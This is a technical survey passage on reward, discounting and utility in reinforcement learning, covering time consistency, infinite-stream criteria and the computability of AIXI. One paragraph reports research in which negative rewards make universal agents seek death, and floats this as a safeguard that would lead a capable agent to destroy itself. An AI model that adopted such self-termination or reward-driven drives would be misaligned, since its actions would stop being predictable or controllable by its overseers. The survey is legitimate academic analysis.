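Suppose a Markov reward with a fixed discount factor γ produced these utilities, with reward R for each step along the high path. Waiting one step before jumping twice would be worth R + 70γ, which has to equal 60, so R = 60 − 70γ. Staying on the high path forever would then be worth R/(1 − γ) = (60 − 70γ)/(1 − γ). By the same reasoning, staying on the middle path forever would be worth (70 − 80γ)/(1 − γ). The middle path would therefore be worth (10 − 10γ)/(1 − γ) = 10 more than the high path, whatever γ is. With γ = 0.9, for example, the middle path would be worth −20 and the high path −30. But the agent values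 the high path 50 more than the middle one.

Pitis solves this by letting the discount factor depend on the state and action. A step along the high path gets a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, so staying there is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, and waiting one step before jumping is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. A step along the middle path gets a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, so staying there is worth 0, and waiting one step before jumping is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70.

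A fixed discount factor is less limiting if the agent always finds the best policy. Pitis proves that, for any fixed factor below 1, some reward function gives the best policy its correct value and makes it optimal. In the cliff example with γ = 0.9, jumping down at once is still best from the high and middle paths. But an agent that hasn't learned to jump would choose the middle path over the high one, though its designer prefers the high one.

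### Two discount factors at once

Suppose an agent weights a reward t steps away by the average of 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ. The weights are 1, 0.70, 0.53, 0.427 and so on. The ratio of each weight to the previous one is 0.70 at first, then 0.757, then 0.806, and it tends to 0.9 as the 0.5ᵗ term becomes negligible.

These preferences aren't stationary. If the agent can have 1 now or 1.35 one step later, it takes the 1, because the 1.35 is worth only 0.70 × 1.35 = 0.945. If both rewards are one step further away, it prefers to wait for the larger one, because that is worth 0.53 × 1.35 ≈ 0.716 and the smaller one is worth 0.70.

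The agent reverses its plan only if it resets its discount weights at each step. At first it plans to wait for the 1.35. One step later, if it again gives the present a weight of 1 and the next step a weight of 0.70, it takes the 1 instead. If it keeps its original weights, it still compares 0.70 with 0.716, so it waits.

An agent that maximises the expectation of one fixed utility function over whole histories never reverses a plan in this way. Suppose it has reached an opening h that had positive probability at the start. The expected utility of its original plan was the sum of two parts, one from histories that begin with h and one from all others. A better continuation after h would have increased the first part without changing the second, so the best plan already included the best continuation. Bowling and colleagues state a similar requirement as a separate axiom, sequential consistency,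 but independence already implies it for openings with positive probability.

An agent with discount weights is therefore time-consistent if, at every age, its weights for the remaining steps are proportional to its original ones. Otherwise the relative weights of some pair of steps change, and some choice of rewards at those steps will make the agent change its mind. (Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter have studied time consistency for agents whose discounting changes with age.) The 1/t² weights from the first section meet the condition if t is counted from the agent's first step, even though they make the agent more patient as it ages. Only discounting by a constant factor lets an agent restart the count at every step without ever reversing a plan.

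The same weights can also come from uncertainty. Suppose an agent doesn't discount, but thinks its process has either a 0.9 or a 0.5 chance of continuing at each step, and considers the two equally likely. The chance of surviving the first step is 0.70. Surviving it is evidence for the 0.9 process, whose probability rises from ½ to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.643. The chance of surviving the next step is then 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757, which is the second factor above. An agent that used 0.70 again after surviving the first step would be ignoring this evidence.

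### Objectives with different time preferences

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers an agent with two objectives, work and play. A step of play earns 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a step of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent adds the two discounted totals, playing forever is worth 1 and working forever is worth 3. Playing once and then working forever is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20, while playing twice first is worth 3.18. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. If it restarts the discounting each day, it makes the same choice every time and ends up playing forever, the worst of the four plans.

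Pitis generalises this to an impossibility theorem. He assumes that each objective satisfies the VNM axioms and dynamic consistency, and requires the combined preference to satisfy them too. He also requires the combined agent to be indifferent between two plans whenever they are equally good under every objective. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the combined utility is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant.

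Suppose two plans have equal value under the second objective but differ by d under the first. If the first objective has weight w₁, their combined values differ by w₁d. Adding the same first step to both plans multiplies the difference under the first objective by its discount factor γ₁, so the combined difference becomes w₁γ₁d. But the combined preference has its own discount factor γ, so this difference must also equal γw₁d, and therefore γ = γ₁. The same argument with the objectives exchanged gives γ = γ₂. A combined preference of this kind is therefore possible only if the objectives have the same discount factor.

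The proof assumes that the weights never change. Pitis avoids the impossibility by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one step of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent gets to work. The reward for an action now depends on the past, but the agent doesn't have to remember its whole history. It needs only one extra number for each objective. (The survival example used the same calculation to update the probabilities of the two processes.)

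The agent's later choices now follow the preferences it had at the first step. Play's weight relative to work's falls to about 0.003 after ten steps, so the more patient objective soon determines almost all its choices. Pitis objects that later decision-makers, such as future generations, shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes forever. He proposes "historical discounting", which gradually replaces the inherited weights with current ones. In one example, the agent's tastes change over the first ten steps until it values play only as an occasional break. If inherited weights count for 90 per cent at each update, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. The agent is no longer strictly time-consistent, but it loses little by its first-step preferences, under which this plan scores 3.105, compared with 3.20 for full commitment.

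### Objections to the axioms

Separability and memorylessness are hard to defend for goals such as variety, fairness between people or keeping a promise, where the value of an act depends on earlier acts. The usual reply is to include the relevant past in the state. If the stamp collector's observations include its album, its reward again depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer's observations contain more than the agent's. This works, but it makes the reward hypothesis less informative. If a state can record the entire history, every utility function on finite histories can be expressed as a Markov reward, and we can no longer use the hypothesis to tell which goals are simple enough to learn.

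Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to the VNM axioms themselves. Like Bowling and colleagues, they note that completeness rules out incomparable values, and they add that experiences, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, may also be incomparable.

Independence conflicts with the choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. The options in the first pair share an 89 per cent chance of one million. Replacing it with an 89 per cent chance of nothing gives the second pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of one million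 too. Abel and colleagues recommend knowing what we give up by using rewards and staying open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't conclude that we should abandon rewards.

These objections apply to expected utility whether or not the agent discounts. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality by distinguishing people's goals from the behaviour with which they pursue them. This answers someone who regards the Allais choices as mistakes, but not someone who endorses them on reflection.

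Goals with constraints raise a similar problem. Suppose a delivery robot must maximise the expected number of parcels it delivers while using at most 10 units of energy on average. Plan A delivers 5 parcels for 10 units, and plan B delivers 8 for 20 units, so only A is acceptable. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays at the depot. B then delivers 4 parcels on average for 10 units, while A delivers 2.5 for 5, so B is acceptable and better. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to conclude that constrained goals don't always fit their account of goals and purposes. The example shows a limit of the theorem, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong with having an energy budget.

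How restrictive the extra axioms are also depends on what counts as expressing a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the goal is a deterministic, memoryless policy, a reward of 1 for following it and −1 for deviating is enough. Ranking all the other policies correctly is much harder. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) use this stricter test in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, partly because training often fails to find the best policy. They compare 17 ways of specifying objectives in environments with finitely many states and actions. Five of these, including long-run average reward, rewards with a finite memory, and logical goals such as "infinitely often", can each express some task that the other four can't. Some more abstract formalisms can express everything these five can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that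 none of them is practical to optimise in general.

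## Can an agent give every period equal weight?

In 1928 the economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments. Henry Sidgwick had already defended equal treatment of all generations (Lauwers 2009, *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*). The formal problem is the same for a single agent that doesn't mind when its rewards arrive (Zame 2007, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*). Such an agent needs a way to compare endless streams without a discount factor.

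### Comparing streams without a discount

The simplest rule is to add up the rewards, but many endless streams have infinite totals. Jonsson (2020), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, sets out several rules that use differences instead. Let the lead of u over v after n steps be u's total so far minus v's. Let the floor of a sequence be its limit or, if it has none, the lowest level that it keeps returning to or approaching. Then u is at least as good as v by

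- long-run average, if the lead divided by n has a floor of at least 0;
- overtaking, if the lead itself has a floor of at least 0;
- average overtaking, if the average of the first n leads has a floor of at least 0;
- the limit of discounting, if u's discounted total minus v's has a floor of at least 0 as the discount factor tends to 1.

| Criterion | 1,0,0,0… against 0,0,0,0… | 1,0,1,0… against 0,1,0,1… |
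|---|---|---|
| Total | First is better, 1 to 0 | No verdict, both infinite |
| Long-run average | Equal, both 0 | Equal, both ½ |
| Overtaking | First is better, lead stays at 1 | First is better, lead alternates between 1 and 0 |
| Average overtaking | First is better by 1 | First is better by ½ |
| Limit of discounting | First is better by 1 | First is better by ½ |

The last entry comes from the discounted difference 1 − γ + γ² − …, which equals 1/(1+γ) and tends to ½.

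Small changes in these definitions can change how streams are ranked. Zame's version of overtaking requires a floor above 0, so it doesn't rank the second pair. Zame's list of criteria that treat periods equally also includes the rule that one stream is better than another if its discounted total is higher for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. But that rule ranks 1,0,0,0… above 0,1,0,0…, because 1 is greater than γ for every γ below 1. Jonsson's version uses the limit of the difference between the discounted totals as γ approaches 1. That limit is 0 here, so the two streams are ranked as equally good.

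### Equal treatment and preferring more

An agent that gives every period equal weight shouldn't care if we rearrange its rewards. But indifference to every rearrangement conflicts with preferring more reward. Take the stream 1,0,1,0,1,0… and change the first 0 to a 1, which gives 1,1,1,0,1,0…. Both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can rearrange the old stream into the new one. We move its first 1 to the place of the new stream's first 1, its second 1 to the place of the second, and so on, and do the same with the 0s. An agent that is indifferent to every rearrangement must therefore be indifferent between the two streams. But the new stream is better in one period and worse in none, so an agent that prefers more reward must prefer it.

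The usual response is to require indifference only to finite rearrangements, which move finitely many entries. Rearrangements that move infinitely many entries can change even the long-run average. For example, if we move the 1s of 1,0,1,0… to steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and put the 0s everywhere else, the average falls from ½ to 0.

Lauwers also considers rearrangements that shuffle entries only within successive blocks of a fixed length. For example, swapping the entries in each block of two turns the stream u = 1,0,1,0… into v = 0,1,0,1…. An agent can be indifferent to these rearrangements and still prefer more, but not if its preferences also satisfy stationarity, the condition from the previous section that putting the same reward in front of two streams doesn't change their ranking. Such an agent would be indifferent between u and v, and so, by stationarity, between 1 followed by u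 and 1 followed by v. But 1 followed by v is u, and v is 0 followed by u. The agent would therefore be indifferent between 1 followed by u and 0 followed by u, which contradicts preferring more because the streams differ only in their first reward.

*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) characterises a utilitarian ranking using a different condition, which is that rearranging two streams in the same way must not change how they rank. Swapping neighbouring periods turns u into v and v into u, so the agent can't prefer either one. If the agent also satisfies stationarity and prefers more to less, it can't be indifferent between them, so it must leave them unranked.

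### No utility function and no explicit description

In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that an agent with complete and transitive preferences can prefer more to less and be indifferent to finite rearrangements. The proof, which Zame sketches, starts by ranking x above y if some finite rearrangement of x is at least as high as y in every period and higher in at least one. This leaves many pairs unranked, including u and v. A theorem by Edward Szpilrajn guarantees that we can extend the ranking to all pairs.

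Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that such preferences can't be continuous, which means that tiny changes to all periods at once can sometimes cause a jump in the ranking. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no real-valued function, continuous or not, can represent them.

To see why, let q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on be a list of the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let s(r) be the stream with a 1 at step n if qₙ is below r and a 0 otherwise. Let s⁺(r) be the same stream with one of its 0s changed to a 1. The agent prefers s⁺(r) to s(r) because of the extra 1. If t is larger than r, s(t) has 1s in infinitely many places where s(r) has 0s. Moving the extra 1 in s⁺(r) to one of those places makes no difference to an agent that gives every period equal weight. Since s(t) is at least as high as the resulting stream at every step and higher at some, the agent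 prefers s(t) to s⁺(r).

Suppose a function U represents these preferences. Each r has an interval between U(s(r)) and U(s⁺(r)), and the intervals for different r don't overlap, so each interval contains a fraction that no other contains. But there are uncountably many values of r and only countably many fractions, so U can't exist.

This matters for expected utility because the VNM theorem gives every sure history a real-valued utility. An agent that satisfies the four VNM axioms over all these streams therefore can't both prefer more in every period and be indifferent to swapping two periods.

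Zame shows that Svensson's preferences have a further problem. If fair coin tosses produce two streams x and y, the event "x is better than y" can't have a probability. Suppose it did. Finite rearrangements don't affect the event, so by a standard zero-one law its probability would be 0 or 1. By symmetry, "y is better than x" would have the same probability, and since the two events can't both be certain, both would have probability 0. The agent would then almost certainly be indifferent between x and y, so some fixed stream z would be exactly as good as almost every stream. Reversing the first toss of x gives a stream that is just as random, so both it and x would almost certainly be as good as z. But these two streams differ only in the first period, where one has a 1 and the other a 0, so they can't be equally good.

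The preference is therefore not measurable, like the function in the second section that flips with every coin toss. Zame concludes that proving such a preference exists requires the axiom of choice, and that no explicitly defined preference can be proved from the usual axioms of set theory to have all the required properties. Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, and doesn't require the agent to prefer an improved stream unless infinitely many periods improve. A designer therefore has no method for building an agent with these preferences.

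(Zame also claimed that equal treatment leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict ranking. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a correction that keeps Zame's title, give a counterexample in which almost all pairs do have one. They confirm that the other theorems hold.)

Letting the agent ignore rare improvements doesn't help much. Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) require a preference for more only when the share of periods that improve keeps returning to some positive level, and they still find no real-valued representation and no explicit construction. If the share must instead stay above a positive level d from some step on, the floor of the average works as a representation for streams of 0s and 1s, because the improvement raises it by at least d.

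### When the average is an expected utility

The long-run average gives each stream a number, but whether it gives an expected utility depends on how we apply it to lotteries. The first section's stream of doubling blocks (one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on) has an average with a floor of ⅓. Exchanging its 0s and 1s gives a stream whose average is 2/7 after 7 steps and 10/31 after 31. These low points also tend to ⅓, so the two streams have the same floor.

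If a fair coin decides which of the two streams the agent gets, the agent's expected reward is ½ at every step. If we apply the criterion to expected rewards, the lottery is worth ½, although each of its outcomes is worth ⅓. This violates independence. The agent is indifferent between the two streams, so mixing either of them with the complementary stream should give equally good lotteries. But mixing the original stream with the complementary one gives the coin toss, worth ½, while mixing the complementary stream with itself gives the same stream, worth ⅓.

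Independence holds if we first find the floor of each history's average and then take the expectation, which here gives ⅓. Venel and Ziliotto (2015) define the long-run average criterion this way in *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The floor of the average is then a bounded, measurable utility function on infinite histories, and the agent maximises its expectation. By Fatou's lemma, a standard result about integrals, this expectation is never higher than the floor of the expected averages.

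The floor of an agent's average reward can be far lower than its expected reward. In a version of an example from Venel and Ziliotto, an agent takes a reward of 0 or 1 at each step. It makes a random choice at about steps 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the last. With probability 0.05 it takes 0 until the next choice, and otherwise it takes 1. Its expected reward is 0.95 at every step. But with probability 1 it chooses 0 infinitely often, and each stretch of 0s is so much longer than all the steps before it that the average falls close to 0. If it chooses 0 at step 256, its average is below 0.004 by step 65,536. The floor of its average is therefore 0 with probability 1.

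The difference often doesn't matter for finding a good policy. Venel and Ziliotto prove that in a broad class of environments, including those with finitely many states that the agent can't fully observe, the best attainable value is the same under both versions. A deterministic policy can come as close to that value as we like. But the two versions can rank other policies differently, and only the version that takes each history's average first is guaranteed to be an expected utility.

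### Leaving some streams unranked

Jonsson's criteria also keep independence, but they do it by giving up completeness. He applies them to expected rewards, but subtracts one stream from the other before taking the floor. For the stream in doubling blocks and its complement, the average difference swings between about ⅓ and −⅓, so neither stream is at least as good as the other. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the difference between them by a constant factor and keeps its sign, so the ranking can't change.

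Jonsson asks which of these criteria an agent should use in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. He starts from five axioms:

- The agent prefers more reward in any period.
- It is indifferent to swapping the rewards of two periods.
- If u is better than v whenever we replace all rewards after step n with 0, for every n from some point on, then u is at least as good as v.
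- Preferences are stationary.
- Adding the same stream to both u and v doesn't change their ranking.

Overtaking satisfies all five, but it may not yield a best policy. In one of Jonsson's examples, an agent chooses between 2,0,2,0… and c,2,0,2…, which is the same stream delayed by a step, with a reward of c added at the start. If c is between 0 and 2, the first stream's lead in total reward alternates between 2 − c, which is positive, and −c, which is negative, so overtaking doesn't rank the streams. Their long-run averages are equal however large c is. Average overtaking uses the mean of the two leads, 1 − c, so it ranks the delayed stream higher if c is more than 1.

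He proves that if a policy is best under any preference that satisfies the five axioms, it is also best by average overtaking. This holds among stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. In this setting average overtaking agrees with the limit of discounting, and it ranks every pair of streams that stationary policies produce. If we also require completeness for these streams and a mild continuity condition, average overtaking is the only possible ranking of them.

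A shorter list of axioms gives the same result. It consists of the first and last of the five, plus a compensation principle. Under this principle, delaying a stream by one step is exactly as good as not delaying it if the agent receives the stream's long-run average during that step. In the example, that average is 1.

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, defend a more cautious criterion for the value of whole worlds. They add up the differences between two outcomes and rank the outcomes only if the order of addition doesn't change the result. This criterion doesn't rank 1,0,1,0… against 0,1,0,1…, but it ranks any two streams that differ in finitely many periods. An agent that can affect only a finite part of an endless future can therefore ignore the rest.

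Risk complicates such criteria. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that we can compare expected values period by period or take the expectation of the total difference, and that these methods can conflict. Suppose a positive whole number n is drawn with probability 1/2ⁿ, and time is divided into blocks, with block n lasting 8ⁿ steps. Policy A earns 1 at every step of block n, and policy B earns ¼ at every step of block n+1. Whatever n is, B earns twice as much in total as A, because its block is eight times as long. But A has the higher expected reward at every step. In block 5, for example, A earns 1 with probability 1/32, while B earns ¼ with probability 1/16, so A's expected reward is twice B's. Both expected totals are infinite. Criteria that use expected rewards, such as Jonsson's, rank A above B, although B is certain to earn more.

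### More than one number

Another option is to represent preferences with something other than a single real number. For the streams that stationary policies produce, an agent using average overtaking compares long-run averages first and breaks ties by the average lead. This lexicographic ordering violates the VNM continuity axiom. The agent prefers 1,1,1… to 1,0,0…, and 1,0,0… to 0,0,0…. But a mixture that gives 1,1,1… with any positive probability p, and 0,0,0… otherwise, has an expected total of pn after n steps, which eventually exceeds the total of 1 from 1,0,0…. So no mixture is exactly as good as 1,0,0…. For the same reason, the agent would give up any one-off bonus for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a permanent raise.

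*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proves that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking ranking on arbitrary streams. Ranking all streams by an explicit list of measurable utilities, compared in order, also can't satisfy both equal treatment of periods and a preference for more, because the resulting ranking would be measurable and Zame's argument would apply.

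Hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, can give a complete ranking. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, a survey of the field, lists hyperreal criteria among the positive results. Lauwers describes what amounts to such a ranking, using a free ultrafilter, which classifies every set of step numbers as large or small. Finite sets are small. For any set, either it or its complement is large, but not both. The overlap of two large sets is large, and so is any set that contains a large one. One stream is better than another if its running total is higher on a large set of steps.

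This construction ranks all streams, places a stream higher if some period gets more and none gets less, and ranks streams equally if they differ only by a finite rearrangement. But no one can explicitly describe a free ultrafilter, and some rankings depend on which one we choose. For example, the running total of 1,0,1,0… is higher than that of 0,1,0,1… after every odd step and equal to it after every even step. The first stream is better if the set of odd numbers is large, and the two are equally good if the set of even numbers is large. Lauwers also points out that some impatience remains. The construction ranks 1,0,0,0… above ½,¼,⅛,…, which also sums to 1 but doesn't reach that total in finitely many steps.

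### Ignoring any finite period, and agents that are never reset

An agent can keep all four VNM axioms if it is indifferent to what happens in any finite stretch of time. The floor of each history's average can then serve as its utility function. But such an agent has no reason to avoid wasting a million steps. The same indifference helps an agent that has to learn about its environment, because it can make finitely many mistakes without lowering its utility, provided it can undo their effects.

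Researchers often use average reward to evaluate agents that run without resets. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) evaluates agents this way, but tests algorithms that discount later rewards. It relies on a result by Julien Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik that a policy that is best for a discount factor close enough to 1 is also best by long-run average. How close the factor must be depends on the environment. If an agent can give up 100 units of reward once to gain 1 more at every later step, it does so only if its factor is above 100/101, or about 0.990. If it has to give up 10,000 units, the factor must exceed about 0.9999.

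In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi and Perez (2025) use average reward to train agents on goals that remain satisfied no matter what finite stretch of events is added at the start, such as lighting a lamp infinitely often. Their method learns without resets in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. It can also maximise an average reward among the policies most likely to meet the goal. In their experiments, it did better than methods based on discounting.

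Some authors argue for weaker assumptions about the environment. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents can't assume they will ever be able to return to an earlier situation. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that such an agent can't estimate its expected total reward, because that would require starting over many times. They propose judging an agent by its regret in the situations it actually meets. At each step, we compare its expected discounted reward from then on with what it would get if it changed its policy in some systematic way, such as always following one fixed policy. We average these differences over all steps.

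This restarts the discounting at every step and gives each situation equal weight, so the discounting within each comparison doesn't favour early rewards overall. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward has a weight of 1 in the comparison that starts when it arrives, 0.9 in the one that starts a step earlier, and so on. These weights add up to almost 10 unless the reward comes near the beginning.

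But low regret doesn't mean that an agent has done well. Suppose that an agent's first action locks it in a room where nothing it does earns any reward. No change of policy would help it after that, so its average regret tends to zero. An agent that stayed outside and earned plenty of reward may still have some regret. Bowling and Elelimy accept that their measure doesn't put agents in a complete order, because different agents meet different situations. They suggest that benchmarks may still have to use expected discounted reward.

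## Must an agent have a utility for every completed future?

An expected-utility representation assigns a number to every infinite history, but at any time an agent has seen only a finite part of its history, from the beginning up to that point, and has had only finite time to calculate. So it may be unable to compute the expected utilities we attribute to it, or to learn which policy has the highest expected utility. It may also not need utilities for complete histories if it can compare its options in some other way.

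### Can a program calculate the value?

Hutter's agent AIXI considers every environment that a program can simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations exactly. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike works out how closely a program can approximate them.

Leike uses a scale of difficulty from logic. A number is computable if a program can approximate it to any desired precision. It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce lower bounds that rise towards it, though we may never know how far they still have to rise. It is limit computable if a program can produce guesses that converge to it, though they may go up and down and we can't tell when they are close. No ordinary program can converge to any harder number, so he requires any ideal of a perfect agent to be at least limit computable.

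If an agent knows its environment, which is computable and never ends, and the discount weights are also computable, a program can find a near-best policy by ignoring everything beyond the effective horizon. Finding an exactly best policy is harder because of ties. If two actions are both worth 0.7, the agent can never rule out a tiny difference between them by improving its approximations. An agent that only wants to be within 0.01 of the best can stop calculating and take either.

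AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to divide one quantity by another: the reward it expects, weighted by probability, and the probability of what it has seen so far. Running more programs for longer gives rising lower bounds on both. Their ratio can rise or fall, so AIXI's value is limit computable, and so is a near-best version of AIXI. (Leike's abstract goes further and says that AIXI itself is not limit computable. His theorem at that level is about the optimal agent for one specially constructed environment, not about AIXI's own mixture of environments.)

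Leike proves that AIXI is not computable, whichever programming language is used to measure program length. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Another program could then simulate an environment that gives reward 0 for as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI assigns this environment some positive weight w. While AIXI follows its policy there, it receives no reward, so the value it expects from continuing eventually falls below w. But the expected value of deviating is at least w, because this environment fits everything AIXI has seen. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

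These results depend on how we define value over an endless horizon. Leike multiplies each reward by the probability of receiving it and adds up the results. Hutter's 2005 definition takes the total reward over the first m steps, multiplies it by the probability of the whole m-step history, and lets m grow. The definitions agree if the interaction is certain to continue. If it can end, Hutter's version drops the rewards in any history that ends before step m, so in the limit it counts only histories that never end.

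Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action B gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The sum of expected rewards is 1 for A and 0.01 for B. Hutter's limit is 0 for A and 0.01 for B, so the agent chooses B and gives up almost all the reward it could have had.

Hutter's limit is also harder to compute. When we add up expected rewards, running the programs for longer can only reveal more reward. But Hutter's limit counts a reward only if the environment then continues forever, and we can't establish that with any finite run. Because of this requirement, even a near-best agent of this kind can be impossible to approximate. Leike proves that for some priors it is not limit computable.

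### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Environments that end are hard to exclude from AIXI's beliefs. Some programs print a few observations and then run forever without printing another, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. For example, after some history, AIXI may assign probability 0.6 to seeing a 1 next and 0.3 to seeing a 0. It assigns the remaining 0.1 to programs that print nothing more.

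Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of this gap. In one, the gap is the chance of death described in the first section, and the agent has utilities for histories that end as well as for those that don't. The agent's value is then an ordinary expectation over both kinds of history, so expected utility theory is unchanged except that the set of outcomes is larger.

Alternatively, we can assume that the history will continue and read the gap as the agent's ignorance of how. The agent then has a set of probability distributions instead of one, containing every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its Choquet expectation, which in this case is the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. We can calculate it by assuming that each interrupted opening is followed by its worst continuation. On this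 reading, the agent needs no utilities for histories that end.

The choice of interpretation can reverse a decision in the example from the first section, which Wyeth and Hutter call the "perilous" environment. Action 1 safely yields 1, while action 2 yields 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before yielding anything.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
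|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | ⅔ |
| Ignorance, where each reward is 1 or 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, where a reward may also be 0 | 1 | ⅔ |
| Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 | 1 | 2 |

Under the death reading, action 2 yields a reward of 2 at step t with probability 1/2ᵗ, and that reward has weight 1/2ᵗ. The expected total is 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, so the cautious policy is better.

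Wyeth and Hutter point out that the worst-case value is higher than this, and their formula gives 4/3. An agent that always takes action 2 gets exactly k payments before the gap with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. These payments are worth 2 − 2/2ᵏ. The worst continuation gives 1 at every later step, which adds 1/2ᵏ. The total is therefore 2 − 1/2ᵏ, and its expected value is 4/3. The supposedly pessimistic agent takes the risk because even the worst continuation gives it a future of 1s, which it would also get from the cautious policy.

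If we add 0 to the list of possible rewards, the value drops back to ⅔, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value always equals the standard value if rewards can't be negative and 0 is on the list. A designer could therefore change the agent's attitude to risk by adding a reward to the list that the agent will never receive.

The ignorance reading makes value easier to compute. If utility is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate both the utility and the probabilities from below, then a program can also approximate the worst-case value from below. This works because extending an opening can only remove possible continuations, so its worst-case utility never falls. The death reading doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each step lowers the agent's utility by 1 until it dies. Each time a program turns out to print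 another observation, the estimated value falls, so the estimates approach the true value from above.

The gain is modest because limit computability is already enough to approximate AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a chance of death, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify expecting the worst. Rescaling avoids both assumptions, but in the perilous environment it amounts to ignoring the danger.

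### Death as a state with zero reward

Interpreting missing probability as the chance of death gives an agent a utility for dying, even if nobody chose one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, take an environment with missing probability and add a state that the agent can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 at every step. The agent enters this state with exactly the missing probability. They prove that every policy has the same value in the original and modified environments.

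This is why agents with negative rewards become suicidal. Subtracting 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it, unless the designer explicitly includes the death state and shifts its reward too. Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safeguard, because an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way.

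An agent also gets one-sided evidence about its own death. If one environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step and another is identical but safe, each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9. After 50 steps, the odds are about 0.5 per cent of what they were. No observation can raise them, because only the agent's death would favour the risky environment, and the agent observes nothing after it dies. Martin and colleagues prove that a surviving AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, even if the true chance remains 0.1.

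This applies only to actions the agent takes. If it has never jumped off a cliff, it has learned nothing about the fall and may go on believing that jumping would kill it.

### Can an agent learn to pursue an endless goal?

An agent can't tell from a finite history whether a lamp will light infinitely often, but it could learn how its environment works and calculate which policy is most likely to make that happen. Yang and colleagues study when this is possible for goals in linear temporal logic, a language that describes endless sequences using operators such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until".

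The goal is a guarantee called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". We choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After some number of samples, the learner must output a policy whose value is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the number of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

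Yang and colleagues prove that a goal in this logic is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the goal is met. "Press the button within a hundred steps" is therefore learnable, but "press the button eventually", "never let the pole fall" and "light the lamp infinitely often" are not, even if the learner can try any action in any state as often as the sample limit allows.

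Their illustration uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a waiting state and aims to reach a treasure eventually. In one environment, action 1 leads to the treasure with probability p and action 2 leads to a trap with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. The best policy repeats the right action until it reaches the treasure, which it does with probability 1. But the learner can't tell the environments apart until it sees a transition. If p is one in a million, a thousand samples have only about a one in a thousand chance of including one. No number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every value of p.

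Discounting removes the difficulty by making the loss from the mistake small. If reaching the treasure is worth 1 with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and p is one in a million, even the best policy is worth only about 0.0001. An agent that picks the wrong action therefore loses almost nothing, whereas with the undiscounted goal it loses everything, however small p is.

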